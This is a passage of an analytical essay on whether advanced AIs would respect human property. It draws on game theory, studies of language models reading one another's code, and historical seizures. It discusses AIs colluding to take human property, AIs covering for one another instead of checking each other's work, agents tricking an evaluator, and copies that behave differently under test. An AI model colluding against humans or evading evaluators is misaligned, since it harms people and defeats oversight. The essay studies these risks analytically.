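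Other experiments have found narrower preferences. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied models that screen job applications. A model may favour résumés it generated over those written by humans or competing AIs, according to TRAILS's summary of the research, *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*. Żatuchin's survey includes one study in which judges gave models from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more, and another in which eight of 20 judges favoured themselves while nine were harder on themselves. Where such preferences exist, they suggest something more like Claude nationalism, and would leave most AIs outside any one model's group.

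Two further studies found biases in language models that need not reflect loyalty to AIs. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the models that had only learned to predict text favoured the group they spoke for and disparaged others, as did some that had received further training. This suggests that models learn to take sides from human writing, but the study didn't test whether they side with AIs. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found that models recommend AI as an investment or a career unusually often, and that giving a job an AI-related title raised the salary they predicted by about 10 percent. Models could have this bias without siding with AIs, just as a human stockbroker could favour AI shares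 without doing so.

None of these experiments had a model decide whether an AI or a human should keep property. A more relevant test would give several models an ownership dispute, tell them which party was an AI, and vary whether the human was working, retired or enhanced. If the models sided with an idle AI but against an idle human, that would suggest they were following a rule about biology.

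### Bills that would write the line into law

Legislatures may draw the line between humans and AIs before AIs can. Grace and Assadi both warned against giving the two groups different legal standing. The slave revolts Assadi cites show how violent such a division can become. Rebels in the Third Servile War crucified captured Roman citizens, and in 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had just led Haiti to independence, ordered the killing of all the French there. In both cases, the killers chose their victims by a category that the slaveholders' laws had made important.

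Some American legislators want to prevent AIs from owning property. Ohio's House Bill 469 would declare AI systems nonsentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also bar them from marrying, leading a business, owning property or bearing liability, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). A House committee held hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. It was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends in December 2026.

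According to Fox News, Missouri's House Bill 1462, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", would also bar AIs from owning property. Idaho's House Bill 720, from 2022, which Fox News also reported on, reserves legal rights and personhood for human beings.

These bills would do little harm to Assadi's plan today, since he doesn't think current models should own property either. They also address a real problem, because a company could try to avoid blame by shifting it to an AI "person" with no money to pay damages. The Ohio bill instead makes people responsible for the AI systems they use. The danger for humans would come later, if such laws were still in force when AIs with stable goals did most of the work. Those AIs would have no property of their own to put at risk by seizing human property, and the law would already separate humans, who can own things, from AIs, who can't. AIs that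 gained control of the legislature could keep that division but give the right to own property to AIs instead of humans.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also settle some of the doubtful cases badly, because it defines AI to include any software capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions, such as learning or problem solving. A brain emulation seems to fit this definition. A woman who had herself emulated could lose her house because the law counted her as an AI. She would then have the same grievance as other AIs, and more reason to side with them against the people who took her house.

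A law could blur the line between humans and AIs by protecting all owners who no longer earn anything and listing them in one register. Retired AIs and idle humans would then depend on the same clause, and AIs close to obsolescence would hesitate to weaken it. They could still amend it to exclude humans by name. Whether that frightened the retired AIs would depend on whether they expected further exclusions.

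## Whether AIs would still judge one another by precedent

A retired AI that wanted to know whether it might be excluded next could look at how other AIs had treated humans. But if AIs could examine one another's intentions directly, they would have better evidence, just as a lender who can read a borrower's bank statements cares less about how he treated his last landlord. They would learn little from the robbery of humans that they couldn't find out anyway, and few of them would fear it as a precedent.

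### Substitutes for a good record

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?* lists several ways in which AIs might come to trust one another without relying on past conduct. The simplest is inspection. One AI gives another a copy of itself, and the second searches the copy for signs of dishonesty or tests whether it steals when it could profit from doing so. Inspection might also show why an AI had voted to rob humans. An AI close to obsolescence could then learn whether humans were robbed because they are biological or because they no longer did useful work.

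If existing minds were too complicated to inspect, an AI could redesign itself so that others could understand it. For example, it might send every decision about other AIs' property through a small component that outsiders could read. It would also have to show that the rest of its mind couldn't bypass that component. Yudkowsky and Soares admit this may be a lot of trouble, but they think the gains from guaranteed deals could be enormous.

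AIs could also build an enforcer together. They would agree on its terms, design it, check the design and then give it control of something important, such as the property register. Each AI would need to trust the enforcer but would not need to trust the other AIs.

Finally, two AIs could merge, or build a single successor to replace them both. If one wanted paperclips and had 60 percent of their combined power, and the other wanted staples, the successor might spend 60 percent of its resources on paperclips and the rest on staples. Neither original AI would have to worry about the other robbing it.

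### Two programs that read each other's code

In a single round of Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, the two sides have no record on which to base trust. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would bring them 3,000 each.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a computer program that chooses for it and can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both players submit the same program, which attacks unless the other program is identical to it. The two texts match, so neither program attacks and each player gets 3,000.

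If one player instead handed in a program that always attacked, the texts would no longer match, so the other program would attack too and the first player would get 1,000 instead of 3,000. A player that switched to a program that never attacked would get nothing. Neither player can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium. The players don't need to know each other's past or expect to meet again, but they must be sure that the programs they read are the ones that will run.

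This program is fragile, because one extra space in either text would start a war. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier program that looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and attacks unless it finds one. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program will both find a proof and cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The program can also cooperate with programs that are written differently, and no opponent can exploit it.

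A program could simulate its opponent instead of looking for a proof, although two programs that naively simulated each other might never finish. *Characterising simulation-based program equilibria* shows that simulation also can't produce every outcome Tennenholtz's method can, unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

Tennenholtz's general result is less encouraging for humans. He proved that programs can sustain any achievable outcome in which each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others united to punish it. Humans who can neither win a fight nor do serious damage could secure almost nothing, so programs could sustain a pact in which AIs respected each other's property and took everything from humans. They could also sustain a pact that protected humans, and mutual attack is an equilibrium too.

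Being able to read one another's code would help AIs keep an agreement, but it wouldn't determine which agreement they made. Assadi thinks they would settle on the existing property system because it is a focal point. But focal points matter most to parties who can't negotiate. AIs that could make binding agreements could negotiate one that gave each of them a share of human property.

### Language models that read each other's programs

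Language models can already predict fairly well what a simple program will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave 12 models the code of 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the programs' names, and 84 percent of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This means it was mostly following the code's logic rather than relying on labels.

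An AI that misjudged one partner in eight would be unwise to risk its savings on those judgments. Newer models may well do better, but the billions of numbers in a neural network are also far harder to read than a program written by a person.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten rounds each time. Before writing a new program, a model could study the one its opponent had used in the previous round, and the new program could read the opponent's new code during play. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to maximise it using deception where it helped. The copies told to use deception did not do much better than their opponents, and the honest copies lost only moderately to the others.

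The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that, relying instead on what their opponents had done in earlier rounds. This fits Assadi's view that AIs would continue to judge one another by past conduct, but only weakly supports it, because simple tit-for-tat strategies work very well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A program that can just copy its opponent's last move has little reason to study code. An AI that could lose its whole fortune in one round would have a much better reason to do so.

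Reading each other's code didn't reliably favour honesty either. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which kinds of copies would spread if the successful ones multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of honest copies and of deceivers were both stable. In a coin-collecting game, the copies that simply maximised their score took over.

AIs may often have only partial information about one another. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program only a belief about which program it faced, as if an AI could question another AI or knew only which company had made it. They tested a small set of programs, not language models, in a prisoner's dilemma. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain and the more likely it was to spread.

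Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger, because AIs that are supposed to check each other's work could cover for each other instead. They conclude that it matters how much AIs are allowed to know about one another. This may also matter for property, because AIs would have to rely more on precedent if people kept them fairly opaque to each other.

Duclaux and colleagues also cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. These reports show that many agents can act jointly, but not that the agents had verified one another's intentions.

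### Why rational AIs might still fail to agree

Assadi rejects the idea that AIs would coordinate perfectly just because they were very rational. He cites two main reasons from bargaining theory why fully rational parties can miss a deal that would benefit both. One party may know something it can't credibly reveal, or may be unable to commit to keeping the deal.

Private information can lead to war. Suppose two AIs, X and Y, are dividing a territory, and a war would destroy 20 percent of its value. X has secretly found a weakness in Y's defences that gives it an 80 percent chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 64 percent of the territory to X and 16 percent to Y, and both would do better if X got 70 percent and Y got 30. But Y thinks the chances are even. X could say it had found a weakness, but Y knows that an AI with even chances would say the same to get a larger share. X could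 prove its claim by showing Y the weakness, but Y would then repair it. So Y offers half, and X attacks because it expects to get more by fighting.

Letting Y inspect X's mind would have the same drawback. A jointly built AI might avoid it by examining both sides and announcing only the odds, if both sides trusted it not to leak anything else.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side can't bind itself to keep it later. A strong AI might promise never to take a weaker AI's savings, and an inspector might find the promise sincere. But the strong AI will go on learning and accepting upgrades, and its goals may drift, so in twenty years it might no longer want to keep its promise. Inspecting its current intentions therefore can't give the weaker AI the guarantee it needs.

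An enforcer could guarantee a pact, but that would not necessarily help anyone outside it. In the model of purges, three players with powers of 3, 4 and 5 spare one another because none can make a binding promise. An enforcer would let the players with 4 and 5 make a binding promise to spare each other and then throw out the third.

Assadi also doubts that AIs could verify each other by sharing their code. He writes that neural networks are "opaque even to themselves" and more like brains than like programs that can be checked by proof. He isn't sure that sharing a network's parameters would give AIs any advantage over humans, whose brains can also be scanned.

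He seems to underrate AIs here. He agreed with Filan that researchers already understand the insides of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains. An AI can also hand over a working copy of itself, which no brain scan can yet provide. If the copy would steal in one in 1,000 tempting situations, an inspector who tried 3,000 of them would have a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. This works only if the copy can't tell a test from a real opportunity, and it would be hard to stage a convincing opportunity to seize half the world's property.

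Assadi also warns that one of the builders of an enforcer AI, which he calls a treaty bot, could hide a back door in it. Less sophisticated parties might be unable to help design it or inspect it properly. He expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but thinks they will have reason to respect property as long as they still predict future behaviour from past behaviour.

### How good the checks would have to be

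Assadi is right that imperfect checks would leave precedent some influence, but that influence might not be enough. In the earlier example, an AI that saw other AIs rob humans raised its estimate of the chance that they would rob any weak owner from 1 percent to 10 percent. Suppose it can also inspect them with a method that never flags an honest AI and catches 90 percent of dishonest ones. If they pass, its estimate falls from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent. If they had left humans alone, passing the same inspection would have lowered its estimate from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. The robbery therefore raises its estimate by only about 1 percentage point with the inspection, compared with 9 without it.

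If the robbery caused the whole increase in danger, the break-even rule gives the largest share of wealth that humans could own and still be protected by AIs' fear of precedent. If humans owned more than this, AIs would gain by robbing them.

| Dishonest AIs that inspection catches | Estimated risk if humans are spared | Estimated risk if humans are robbed | Largest human share protected |
|---|---|---|---|
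| None | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

Each time AIs made their inspections ten times better, precedent would protect about a tenth as much human property. Imperfect verification could defeat the precedent argument while humans were still rich, but once they owned very little, even a small remaining doubt might protect them.

These figures assume that every AI can inspect every other AI equally well, but strong AIs could probably inspect weak ones easily, while weak AIs might not understand strong ones at all. The precedent argument relies mainly on weak AIs' fear, and weak AIs would be the last to get reliable reassurance. They could ask one strong AI to inspect another, but they would then have to trust the inspector, and the strong AIs might all gain from deceiving them.

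Inspection could also make plotting easier or harder. If plotters could first screen out nine-tenths of the likely informers, the chance of exposure after 100 approaches would fall from the earlier example's 63 percent to about 10 percent. But if AIs inspected one another routinely, someone might discover the plot before the plotters approached anybody. The effect would therefore depend largely on whether an AI could refuse an inspection without arousing suspicion.

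### Whether humans could take part

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could use these methods among themselves but not with humans. If an AI offered to build a trusted third AI with humans, the humans would probably lack the skill to propose a safe design of their own or to tell an honest proposal from a swindle. Minds above some level of skill may be able to spot swindlers reliably, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it extremely unlikely that humans have reached that level.

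But checking something can be far easier than designing it. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Someone who trusts the checker can accept a proof that she could never have found and may not understand. Weak AIs and humans might use such a checker on an enforcer that stronger minds designed. The hard part would be stating exactly what the proof should establish. A proof that an enforcer never changes the property register without the owner's consent would be useless if the enforcer could manipulate the owner into consenting.

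Humans would need bargaining power to join the pact, even if they understood AIs perfectly. A woman who could read every thought of an AI that planned to take her house would know she was about to lose it. To stop the AI, she would need something to offer it or some way to hurt it. Humans have both while AIs still depend on their labour and their laws, so that would be the time to build an enforcer whose terms covered human property. If AIs could not undo the agreement later, it would protect humans even after they had become powerless. Verification could therefore help humans too, if it arrived before they lost their bargaining power.

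### The ice cream seller and the next leap

Assadi thinks humans could keep their property even if they were left out of the AIs' most advanced arrangements, just as an ice cream seller keeps his cart even though Amazon is far more sophisticated. Large companies audit one another in ways the seller couldn't manage, and this doesn't lead them to rob him. But these companies still rely on the same courts as the seller. If AIs had their own enforcer, they might no longer need the courts that protected humans.

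Filan thought the example showed that few differences in sophistication amount to real leaps in coordination, but he still expected further leaps. When asked what the next one might be, he suggested the ability to simulate others accurately. He admitted he couldn't say much about other leaps, but thought he deserved some leeway because he was describing something humans might not be able to understand.

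Before starting a business with someone, Assadi would like to simulate that person in a thousand scenarios to see whether they would commit fraud. He thought humans could be simulated too, because somebody could emulate a person's brain or train a model on human data. But that would let AIs check whether a human was trustworthy without letting the human check the AIs.

Two AIs that could simulate each other might cooperate without communicating, because each could work out that the other would cooperate only if it did too. This is known as acausal coordination. Assadi accepts that it could work between agents who know a great deal about each other, but rejects the idea that an agent could bargain this way with a partner it knows nothing about, since one could imagine a partner making any demand.

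He was less impressed by merging. He told Filan that it seemed like something people talk about because it sounds cool, and that he knew of no practical use for averaging the parameters of two models. Filan mentioned some academic work on it but agreed that it wasn't widely used. Still, two AIs could achieve the same result by building a new AI with both their goals and transferring their property to it.

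Assadi also replied that the next leap might never come, and that if only some AIs could make it, the others would again have reason to fear that their property would be taken next.

### An AI that needs no one's trust

A singleton would need neither precedent nor verification. AIs that merged completely would become a singleton even if none of them had conquered the others.

Assadi worries most about a singleton that emerges very quickly. He told Filan that a single AI that pulled ahead slowly, or 20 AIs that did so quickly, would be less dangerous but still worse than gradual progress by many AIs.

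For one AI to pull ahead so quickly, AI research would probably have to accelerate itself. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort so far. If AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling their efficiency also doubles the pace of their research. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency then takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 3.4 years, though physical limits would intervene sooner. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing. The dividing line is an *r* of 1, where every doubling takes the same amount of time.

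Assadi notes that most reliable estimates of *r* from other fields, such as soybean yields, are below 1, although estimates for semiconductors lie between 2.5 and 5. For recent AI, he puts the chance that *r* is above 1 at perhaps 50 percent. But recent progress also relied on more chips and more data. A software explosion would leave no time to build many new chips, and AIs would have to produce all their own data. Without outside data, they could discover new facts about chess but not about geography. He therefore lowers his estimate of the chance of a software explosion to between 5 and 10 percent.

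His reasons support a lower number, but he doesn't show why it should be so much lower. If fixed chips and data only halved the 50 percent, the chance would still be 25 percent. AIs taking over most of the research at AI companies wouldn't settle the question, because *r* measures how much progress a given amount of effort yields, regardless of who supplies it. It would be stronger evidence if a company's software kept improving faster and faster while its stock of chips stayed the same.

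Assadi told Filan that the risk of catastrophe was 5 to 10 percent with AI property rights and perhaps twice that without them. This estimate depends heavily on the chance of a software explosion. At the middle of each range, the chance of an explosion is 7.5 percent, and the risk of catastrophe is 7.5 percent with property rights and 15 percent without them. If every explosion led to catastrophe, explosions would account for all the risk that remained with property rights, so those rights would have to lower the risk in every other future from about 8 percent to zero. If only half of explosions led to catastrophe, they would have to lower it from about 12 percent to 4 percent.

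Assadi's figures therefore hold only if property rights would work very well wherever they could work at all. They also leave little room for a higher chance of an explosion. If that chance were 25 percent and half of explosions ended in catastrophe, the risk from explosions alone would be 12.5 percent, more than his whole estimate for a world with AI property rights. He thinks any remedy for this danger would have to come from something other than property rights, and he likes the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's idea of making companies pay punitive damages if they come close to causing an explosion.

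## What past seizures from one group did to other owners

Assadi agreed with Filan that property rights are hard to restore once somebody has broken them, and said the result could be "a kind of chain reaction". Governments have often seized property from particular groups, so history offers some evidence on whether he is right. If he is, other owners should have become less secure or invested less after these seizures, whereas under the outgroup reply they should have carried on much as before.

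### War Communism took from everyone

Assadi's main example is War Communism, the policy from 1918 to 1921 under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned food from peasants and banned private trade. He told Filan that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people.

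His output figures are roughly right. In *An Economic History of the USSR*, the economist Alec Nove puts the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at 21 percent of its 1913 level, all industry at 31 percent and agriculture at 60 percent. The 80 percent fall applies to large-scale industry, while industry as a whole fell by about 70 percent. Both declines are measured from 1913, so they include damage from the First World War.

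Later research dates more of the damage to the years after the Bolsheviks took power. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) found that the Russian economy did somewhat better during the world war than historians had thought, and correspondingly worse during the civil war. An earlier summary of the same research, *Russia's Real National Income* (Harrison and Markevich, 2010), places the worse performance under War Communism instead. The policy and the civil war fell in the same years, so national totals can't show how much damage each did.

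Even if the policy caused the entire collapse, that would be little evidence for or against the outgroup reply. A peasant who planted less because soldiers would take his surplus was responding to direct robbery, not to a precedent. War Communism shows what happens when almost no owner is safe, and both sides already agree that this is disastrous. Testing the reply requires cases in which a government or a majority robbed one group while claiming to respect everyone else's property.

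### American slavery and white property

For about two centuries, slavery existed alongside a well-developed law of property in the American colonies and then the United States. By 1860, slaveholders held almost 4 million people, whom they could sell, mortgage and bequeath. White Americans who owned farms, ships or shares did not generally conclude that they might be enslaved or robbed next.

Slavery also did not visibly discourage white owners from investing. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that income per person in the South, counting enslaved people, grew by 1.7 percent a year between 1840 and 1860, compared with 1.3 percent in the North. The economic historian Gavin Wright attributed much of this growth to exceptional demand for cotton, which could have hidden some loss of confidence. But planters borrowed heavily, and distant lenders were willing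 to lend to them, which would be hard to reconcile with a serious loss of confidence.

Most enslaved people had never owned property under American law, so their treatment is limited evidence about what happens when a society expels existing owners. Anthony Johnson's case, which T. H. Breen and Stephen Innes describe in *Myne Owne Ground* (1980), is closer to such an expulsion. Johnson came to Virginia from Africa as a bound labourer in the 1620s, gained his freedom and acquired 250 acres. After he died in 1670, a jury held that he had been "a negro and by consequence an alien", and that his land therefore belonged to the Crown. His white neighbours, who held land under the same law, went on buying and selling theirs.

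Slavery also made free black Americans less secure. By 1860 there were almost half a million of them, and many could not count on staying free. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 denied a jury trial to anyone accused of having escaped, and paid the official who decided the case $10 for sending the accused south but only $5 for letting him go. In 1859, Arkansas ordered free black people to leave the state or face enslavement. The danger spread to people of the same race as the enslaved and largely stopped there, as we would expect if the outgroup reply is right.

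Slaveholders eventually lost this property, worth around $3 billion, without compensation, but in a civil war with other white Americans over slavery itself. Some northerners had warned that the slaveholders' political power also threatened white liberty, which resembles the precedent argument, but it took generations for enough northerners to resist. A selfish AI that expected its gains to last that long might well have joined the slaveholders.

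### Uganda after the expulsion of Asians

The seizures in Uganda seem to support the precedent argument much more strongly. In August 1972, the dictator Idi Amin gave the country's Asians 90 days to leave. About 50,000 left, and the government gave more than 5,000 of their firms, farms and estates to soldiers, officials and other supporters. The order exempted Asians who were Ugandan citizens, but officials rejected many of their papers.

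By commonly cited figures, Uganda's national output fell by 5 percent between 1972 and 1975, and its manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds between 1972 and 1979, from 740 million Ugandan shillings to 254 million. Wages lost most of their value over the decade.

Within months of expelling Uganda's Asians, Amin also took over British-owned tea estates and other companies. In 1975, he decreed that all land belonged to the state and turned freeholds into leases. This weakened the titles of African landowners whose only link to the Asians was that they too owned property. Officials enforced little of the decree, but landowners could hardly have predicted that.

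It is less clear that the expulsion caused any of this. Amin had taken power in a coup the year before, and his soldiers had already massacred members of ethnic groups he distrusted, so other owners had good reason to fear him even without the expulsion. The expulsion may have made later seizures easier by showing him that he could reward supporters with other people's businesses, or it may only have revealed what kind of ruler he was. White Americans in 1850 could rely on courts, elected legislatures and a long record of respecting one another's titles, while Ugandans in 1972 had none of these. The two cases are consistent with the idea that a seizure spreads fear mainly among owners who have no other reason to trust those in charge.

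The fall in output is also a poor measure of how much confidence other owners lost, because Uganda lost the Asians who ran much of its commerce and industry. A sugar mill would have produced less without its managers even if every African owner had felt safe. Manufacturing, where Asian skills were concentrated, seems to have suffered far more than the whole economy, although the figures cover different periods. If humans were obsolete, AIs would lose no skills by taking their property, so they would not suffer this part of the damage.

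*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) compares large firms in Nazi Germany that lost Jewish managers after 1933 with firms that did not. Those that lost managers had lower share prices, dividends and returns for years, and the expulsions reduced the total value of German firms by about 1.8 percent of national income. A general loss of confidence would have affected both groups of firms, so the gap mostly reflects the loss of the managers themselves. In the scenario in dispute, that gap would be close to zero.

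### Foreign firms with different passports

The effects of a seizure are hard to isolate in a single country, because a government that takes one group's property usually does other things at the same time. Disputes between governments and foreign firms are common enough to compare statistically, and the firms are easy to group by nationality.

The political scientist Rachel Wellhausen, in *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), argues that when a government breaks its contract with a foreign firm, other firms from the same country treat it as a warning, while firms from elsewhere respond with "apparent indifference". The first chapter, *Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World*, begins with a fire that killed nine people at a Russian-owned casino in Ukraine in 2009. Ukraine ordered every gambling establishment to close. A day later, almost half the casinos seemed to have reopened, including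 other branches of the Russian firm. An Estonian company with 24 casinos stayed shut, then sold up and estimated its losses at about $28 million.

Firms from the same country have practical reasons to watch one another. They often rely on the same investment treaty and diplomats, and a quarrel between their home government and the host government can hurt all of them. In 2012, Argentina nationalised a Spanish-owned energy company, and Spain retaliated by cutting off imports of Argentine biodiesel worth about $1 billion a year. The European Union passed only a non-binding resolution. Within months, Argentina was seeking investors for the company in Britain and elsewhere.

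Wellhausen (2012) examined 280 public lawsuits that foreign investors brought against governments between 1998 and 2008 in the doctoral dissertation *When Governments Break Contracts*. A suit reduced the following year's investment from the firm's home country by $28.3 million on average, about a third of the average yearly flow of $83.2 million between a pair of countries. Suits by firms of other nationalities had no significant effect on that investment.

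Seizures could still have a small effect on investors of other nationalities. Converted into dollars at the same rate, her estimate for them is a loss of about $0.3 million, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of about $5 million to a gain of about $4 million. A loss of $5 million would be only 6 percent of the average flow from one country. But if investors in each of 30 other countries held back that much, the total would be $150 million, about five times the loss from the victim's own country. Her results make a panic among other investors very unlikely, but they can't exclude mild caution. Under the break-even rule, mild caution could be enough to protect humans who owned very little.

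The main result has weaknesses too. It is based on lawsuits, most of which don't follow an outright seizure, and it loses statistical significance when Wellhausen controls for trade agreements or military disputes. Adding either control also shrinks the sample considerably.

Wellhausen also found that governments break contracts more often when their foreign investors come from many countries, because if one nationality leaves, the others still supply capital. The effect is modest. Each additional nationality, weighted by how much it invests, is associated with about a tenth of a point more risk on a 12-point scale. But the finding is a problem for the precedent argument, which relies on a world with many separate owners. If there were dozens of kinds of AI and each worried only about its own property, a coalition could seize the property of any one kind without losing the cooperation of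 the others.

In *Heterogeneity in How Investors Respond to Disputes*, a 2020 conference draft, Shim, Jung and Owen found a different pattern in new foreign projects across 126 developing countries and 20 industries between 2003 and 2015. A dispute discouraged later investment in the same industry when firms could enter it without much fixed capital. It had no significant effect in industries such as oil, telecommunications and utilities, where new entrants must invest heavily in assets they can't move.

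This is surprising, because oil fields and power stations are among the easiest things for a government to seize. Shim and colleagues suggest that a dispute also creates an opportunity for the victim's rivals. When Burkina Faso took back the rights to an enormous manganese deposit from one mining company, many others were interested in replacing it, even though there had already been an earlier dispute over the deposit. AIs might likewise see the seizure of human land as a chance to get some of it, especially if they thought the reasons for the seizure applied only to the previous owner.

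Some studies do find wider effects on owners other than the victim. According to a summary by Shim and colleagues, Todd Allee and Clint Peinhardt found in 2011 that disputes reduce a country's foreign investment overall. *Bilateral Investment Treaties Do Work; Until They Don't* (Aisbett, Busse and Nunnenkamp, 2016) suggests that the harm falls on investment from countries whose treaties with the host government are supposed to protect it. On this account, a dispute makes investors doubt that a treaty will deter violations. Assadi gives a similar reason for putting humans and AIs under one property law.

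The type of government action also matters. *Do Investor–State Disputes (Still) Harm FDI?* (2021) examined 812 disputes going back to 1987 and found harm to foreign investment only when a firm alleged direct expropriation. Even that harm has shrunk over time. The paper's explanation is that firms now bring many more claims, often about vaguer matters such as unfair treatment, and win fewer of them, so investors learn less from the average claim. A seizure of all human property would be direct and obvious, so it is the sort of event most likely to alarm other owners.

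Wellhausen reports in *International Investment Law and Foreign Direct Reinvestment* that investors that sued a government between 1990 and 2015 invested in the same country again at least 31 percent of the time. If owners who say a government took their property can overlook it for a good enough return, owners who lost nothing presumably can too.

### Why merchants needed guilds

Medieval rulers faced a similar choice. A city that depended on foreign traders could still profit by seizing the goods of a few of them, or by failing to protect them from their rivals. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast explain in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994) why the fear of losing trade often wasn't enough to stop this.

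In the model, a city earns more as more merchants come, but each additional merchant adds less than the one before. At the most profitable level of trade, one merchant more or less makes no difference to the ruler's income. If he robs a merchant and only she and a few friends stay away, he keeps her goods and loses almost nothing. He will be deterred only if he expects to lose a large part of the trade, so merchants he hasn't robbed have to leave as well.

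Merchants also have to stay away when the ruler tries to win them back. A boycott makes trade scarce, so the ruler can offer excellent terms to anyone who breaks it. Even merchants who had agreed to the boycott would be tempted to return, and a ruler who foresaw this wouldn't fear a boycott. Guilds helped because they could tell members when to leave and punish those who didn't.

In 1358, the Hanseatic League, an association of mostly German trading towns, announced an embargo on Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any member that broke it. Bruges offered special privileges to Cologne, a League member, but Cologne refused. Bruges came to terms with the League in 1360.

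The study is encouraging in that it shows selfish traders giving up profits after someone else's loss. But their guilds could punish them if they didn't, and without the guilds, the fear of being next had not been enough. The guilds also protected their own members, who brought trade. Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *Institutions and European Trade* (2011) that guilds mainly sought privileges for themselves and often used their power against outsiders. AIs could form a guild too, but they would need a reason to admit humans who had no trade to withdraw.

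### Conquest and persecution

Assadi also thinks people exaggerate how often stronger societies take everything from weaker ones. He told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the Mongols dropped a plan to kill the Chinese and turn their country into pasture in favor of taxing them. He thinks the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s was a mistake because it taught other tribes not to trust the United States and made later wars worse. The hardest case for his view is Tasmania, where British settlers took everything. He thinks the Tasmanians had fallen so far behind technologically, and had so little political authority, that nobody could negotiate with them.

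The examples of restraint offer little reassurance to obsolete humans, because conquerors spared people who were useful to them, not to avoid setting a precedent. They kept local nobles because people already obeyed them, and the Mongols spared Chinese farmers because living farmers could pay taxes.

Assadi is right that removing the eastern tribes was expensive. The Seminoles in Florida resisted, and the United States spent at least $30 million and lost about 1,500 soldiers in the resulting war. But that war began in 1835, three years before the army marched most of the Cherokees west, so the Seminoles were fighting their own removal, not reacting to the Cherokees'. Western tribes had good reason to distrust the government afterwards, yet many kept signing treaties with it until Congress ended the practice in 1871. The earlier policy was also less benign than Assadi suggests. In 1803, Thomas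 Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay.

White owners do not seem to have been alarmed. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery. In *Unworthy Republic* (2020), the historian Claudio Saunt describes how investors in New York and Boston helped finance the dispossession of southern tribes and speculated in the land. Removal may have damaged the government's reputation among Indians, but it attracted capital from others.

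Historians also dispute much of Assadi's account of Tasmania. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that Aboriginal leaders did negotiate, and that they agreed to leave the main island in return for promises that the colonial government broke. Disease killed most of the people the government moved to Flinders Island, but Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, and thousands of Tasmanians today descend from them. The war killed more than 200 colonists, but settlers kept expanding their farms and flocks during it. If negotiation was possible, Tasmania is even stronger evidence against the precedent argument, because the colonists broke an agreement and other owners still didn't mind.

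Niemöller was right that persecution could reach people who had felt safe. The Nazis arrested him in 1937 and held him until 1945. Fritz Thyssen, a steel magnate who had helped finance them, lost his fortune after he opposed the war and fled in 1939. But Christoph Buchheim and Jonas Scherner found in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (2006) that industrial firms generally kept their property and much of their freedom to make contracts, even as the state directed the economy towards war. For most non-Jewish owners, the danger came from opposing the regime, so they could avoid it by keeping quiet.

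### Differences between human owners and AIs

Several differences suggest that a seizure of human property would alarm AIs less than these cases alarmed people. Sympathy or family ties may partly explain the strong reactions, and AIs indifferent to humans would have neither. In cases such as Georgia, people barely reacted, and AIs with equally good reasons to trust one another probably wouldn't either.

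Uganda lost skilled people through its seizure, which AIs would not, but AIs would also gain much less than slaveholders did. Slaveholders took their victims' work for life and then their children's, whereas AIs would gain only what humans owned. A smaller loss of confidence in property rights could therefore make the seizure unprofitable for AIs.

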